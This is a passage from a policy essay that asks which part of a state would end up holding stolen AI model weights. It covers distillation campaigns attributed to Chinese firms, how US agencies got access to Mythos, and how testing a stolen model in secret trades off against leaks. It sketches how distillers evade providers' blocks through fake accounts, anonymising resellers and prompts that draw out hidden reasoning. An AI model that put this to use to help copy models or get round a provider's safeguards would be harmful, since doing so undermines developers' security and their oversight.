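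But the service also wants credit, which it can get only by telling the leader what it has. Once the leader knows, the service may lose control of the model, much as Soviet military intelligence lost Klaus Fuchs to state security when the atomic bomb became a priority. Waiting is also risky, because Norland's own companies may catch up within months.

A company is better placed than an intelligence service to hold a stolen model because it has more computing power and skilled staff, although a service running the model for a few hundred officers would need far fewer computers than a company offering it to the public. Even the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*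 (2026).

The armed forces have a strong claim to the model in a crisis. A leader who expects a war may care more about disabling Sutland's networks than about spying on its communications. The military may also have carried out the theft, since both Russia and China have military hackers. In that case, the military would already have the model.

If a civilian service stole the model, the generals may not know about the theft, and so may not ask for the model. In China, many of the officers who would have to ask Xi for it hold only acting posts. Most military work also doesn't require a frontier model. An army can translate manuals or plan deliveries with a model that anyone can download, so it has reason to press for a stolen one mainly for tasks that free models can't do well enough.

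A company could turn the model into a product that millions of people would use. Spies have helped civilian industry before. Hackers working for the MSS broke into Western suppliers to help the makers of the C919 airliner, and the ministry now helps companies obtain chips. Lohn thinks that Chinese developers are competing to spread cheap, freely available models as widely as possible, while American companies are trying to build the most capable model at any cost. A government that wanted to spread models widely would gain little by keeping a stolen one inside a spy agency.

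But a company is also the holder most likely to be caught, because its employees change jobs and anyone can test its weights if it publishes them. If caught, it could lose foreign customers. An open handoff therefore looks unlikely unless Norland has stopped worrying about discovery. The service could disguise the handoff by keeping the weights and giving the company only training examples that the model had written.

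The nearest precedent for a joint programme is the wartime Soviet atomic project, whose scientific director worked from stolen reports. A joint programme would settle the dispute over ownership, because everyone in it would answer to the country's leader. It would also let company engineers work on the model without the weights leaving the site. A leader who fears a coup might also like that no single service would control the model.

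However, it would be slow to start. Choosing a site, vetting several hundred people and agreeing on who commands them could easily take six months, and by then the model would have lost much of its lead. Foreign intelligence services might also notice when well-known researchers stopped publishing. The effort would make more sense for a leader who expected to steal several models, or who had already brought the country's researchers together for other reasons.

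### What analysts have assumed

The best-known study of how to prevent such a theft is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and described five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They did not examine which part of a state would receive the weights. A company needs much the same defences whether the hackers work for an army or a ministry.

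*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, uses RAND's levels to show how poorly a fictional American company is protected against foreign states. In the scenario, China's leaders start in mid-2026 to bring the country's best AI researchers into a national group led by its top company, and they build a secure zone for the group at a nuclear power station. They think they can probably steal the American company's weights only once, so they must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. They order the theft in February 2027, and the stolen model goes to the national group.

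Kokotajlo and colleagues give reasons for the merger, chiefly that China is short of chips and falling behind. They assume the handoff, which is reasonable within their story because the leaders ordered the theft for an existing programme. The handoff is harder to assume if a provincial office of the MSS steals a model on its own initiative, before anyone in Beijing has decided who should have it. China's leading companies had not visibly merged by September 2026, when American agencies accused six of them of running separate copying campaigns, although a secret programme could exist alongside those companies.

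The Cipher Brief's opinion article, apparently from the spring of 2025, predicted that stolen models "would likely be used militarily". Its evidence was that the Chinese military already used American open-source models. That shows the military would find a stolen model useful, but it is poor evidence that the military would get one. Anyone can download an open model, but the military could get a stolen one only if the thief or the leader agreed.

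In the same article, Chinese companies also receive stolen models and distil them into smaller, cheaper ones, an approach the article calls "take and transfer". It therefore assumes at least two recipients but does not explain who would choose between them.

Lohn discussed China's possible motives but did not name a holder. He thought China might want American models for hacking, and might want weights, training methods and chips to strengthen its own industry and weaken American companies abroad. The hacking motive suggests that an intelligence service or the military would hold a stolen model, while the industrial motive suggests a company. Who holds the model may therefore depend on what it does best. An intelligence service would be keener to keep a model like Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking, than one that was slightly better at answering customers' questions.

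The line between a company and the military may also be less clear than the four outcomes imply. In June 2025 an anonymous American official told Reuters that the AI company DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. China's defence ministry called this a "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). If the official was right, a company that received a stolen model might soon use it for the military.

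### Copying a model without spies

Chinese companies can copy some of what American models can do without any help from an intelligence service. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American civilian networks, accused six of them of distillation on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* listed the allegations:

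| Company | What the agencies say it copied | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Data on how models reason and learn | No date given |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

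Suppose a developer wants its model to write better code. It opens accounts under false names, or buys access from a reseller whose system removes information identifying the customer. It sends the American model thousands of programming tasks and saves the answers. It may also ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out, because that reasoning is useful for training and AI companies often hide it. If the American company blocks one route, the developer's software switches to another. The developer then trains its own model on what it has collected.

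The developer never has the American weights. From the start, it holds what it copied, so there is no handoff and no intelligence service can claim originator control.

The Chinese government's role is unclear. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had gone ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness", which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* also reported. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went a little further and described the practice as tacitly encouraged, though not directed, by leaders in Beijing, which still falls short of a state operation.

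None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. On 9 September, the commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American firms also use, including on Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

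The ministry had responded in much the same way in July, when the White House accused Moonshot AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated that statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, noted that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. These positions are awkward together but consistent, because a government can think a practice is normal and still deny a particular accusation.

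Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the July accusation. He said that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 by copying from Fable 5, the Mythos-class model that Anthropic had put on general sale. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported a joking reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, who said the company must have set a Guinness world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

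Xia had a point, because a company cannot build a frontier model from another model's answers in two weeks. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 appeared. The agencies later accused Moonshot of using 18 American models in a campaign that began in mid-2025. Moonshot could have done most of the work without Fable's answers, then used them in the last stage of training.

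In July, researchers complained that there was no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The September advisory was much more detailed, though outsiders can't check the account records behind such claims. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. The review is better evidence that the practice is widespread, because the organisations wrote these documents for their own purposes and had no reason to support an American accusation.

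Distillation makes a company less likely to want stolen weights, because it provides part of the benefit with less legal risk. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibited distillation.

That could change if distillation becomes harder. The agencies recommended that American companies secretly alter their answers to suspected copiers, although honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. In April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation. A developer that lost both its foreign computing and its supply of answers would have more reason to accept stolen weights, but fewer computers to run them on. A developer also cannot distil a model it cannot query, so an unreleased model would be worth stealing even if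 distillation remained easy.

### How American agencies shared out Mythos

In 2026, parts of the American government competed for access to Mythos. This is the best public evidence of how a state allocates a powerful model that is hard to get, although Mythos was not stolen.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations instead of releasing it to the public. By April the NSA was using it, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it. CISA did not have it, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Treasury was still negotiating for access.

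The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The dispute arose because the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. In February the department moved to cut Anthropic off and to make its own suppliers do the same. Two sources nevertheless told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos, and one said the department was using it more widely.

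Current and former officials later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that important tests were under way to see whether Mythos could help break into highly protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Here the model's value for hacking outweighed the department's own ban.

CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, some two months after the NSA's use became known. It still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Technology officials at other agencies had the same complaint in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and faced further cuts, so it may have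 waited longer because it was too weak to press its case, rather than because attackers come before defenders.

The White House intervened mostly to keep the number of users down. It opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that its reasons were security and computing power. Anthropic replied, "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June the commerce secretary ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

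Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By August the NSA had a major part in a voluntary government programme for testing models, and a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

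In the American case, an agency with an urgent use for the model got it early, and the country's leadership made rules afterwards. Norland's state security service would be in an even stronger position because it would already have the weights, whereas Anthropic kept them and could decide who could use the model. American agencies knew that Mythos existed because Anthropic had announced it, but Norland's army might not hear about the stolen model for months.

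The comparison is imperfect because none of the American agencies had to protect a source or hide where the model came from. Those pressures would give a thief more reason to keep the number of users small. The service that stole the model would most likely be the first to hold it, and one early use would probably be hacking. If a company benefits later, the service is more likely to give it training examples than the weights. The main exception would be a theft ordered by the leader for a joint programme that was already running.

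### Secrecy and safe handling

A stolen model could harm its holder, and it could harm other people if the holder loses control of it or lets it spread. Some of the maker's safeguards may be separate programs that check requests and answers, and a thief who copied only the weights would not have them. The holder would need to build replacements and test the model again.

Keeping the model in a small compartment makes testing less effective. Suppose the model has one serious fault and each tester independently has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of *n* testers finds it is 1 − 0.9*ⁿ*. Suppose each tester also has a 0.5 percent chance per year of leaking the weights. The chance of a leak within a year is 1 − 0.995*ⁿ*.

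| Testers | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 99% | 22% |

With 20 testers instead of five, the chance of finding the fault more than doubles and the risk of a leak rises by 7 percentage points. Adding another 30 testers raises the chance of finding the fault by only 12 points and the risk of a leak by about as much. The right number depends on how bad the fault and the leak would be, but on these assumptions five is probably too few.

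The formula overstates a compartment's ability to find faults, because officers who trained together and use the same methods tend to miss the same ones. Twenty of them may find fewer faults than ten people from different laboratories would. If nobody outside the service knows about the model, no outsider can tell the service's chief that the tests were poor. The chief may already have told the leader that the model is a triumph, much as the KGB insisted that its stolen machines were the best in the West.

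It is also unfair to the compartment because testers do not need a copy of the weights. They can send questions to a model that runs on the service's computers, just as organisations can test Mythos while Anthropic keeps the weights. Testers could still reveal the theft, which would hurt Norland but might help everyone else, since Sutland's company would learn that it needed better security. Leaked weights, however, could endanger many countries, including Norland. A service that treats both kinds of leak as equally serious will admit too few testers.

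American officials have had a related dispute over who should test new models. People involved called it a "knife fight", according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. After Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to examine such models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce Department officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as part of a weapons programme.

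The national security officials had a reasonable case, because professional hackers can judge a hacking model better than most civilian testers. The Commerce Department's objection applies more strongly to a stolen model, whose makers would refuse to help if they knew about the theft. Norland's service would understand hacking well but might know very little about, for example, how the model behaves when it works unsupervised for a week.

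The military might test a model more thoroughly than a small service would, if it treated the model like a new weapon. But in a war it could also quickly give the model to thousands of people, and commanders would have little patience for further tests. A joint programme would let more kinds of expert examine the model while keeping the weights in one place. This looks like the best of the four outcomes for testing, provided that the programme's engineers can report bad results to someone other than a director who has promised success.

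A company that openly received the model could use its own safety staff and learn from customers who found faults. It would also have many more users, and if it published the weights, nobody could recall them. A disguised handoff would bring fewer of these benefits. Engineers who thought the training examples came from a domestic model would not know to look for faults Sutland had planted. If they found one anyway, they could not warn Sutland's company, whose own customers might be using the same model. The new product could reach millions of people while only a few officers in Norland's security service knew its real origin.
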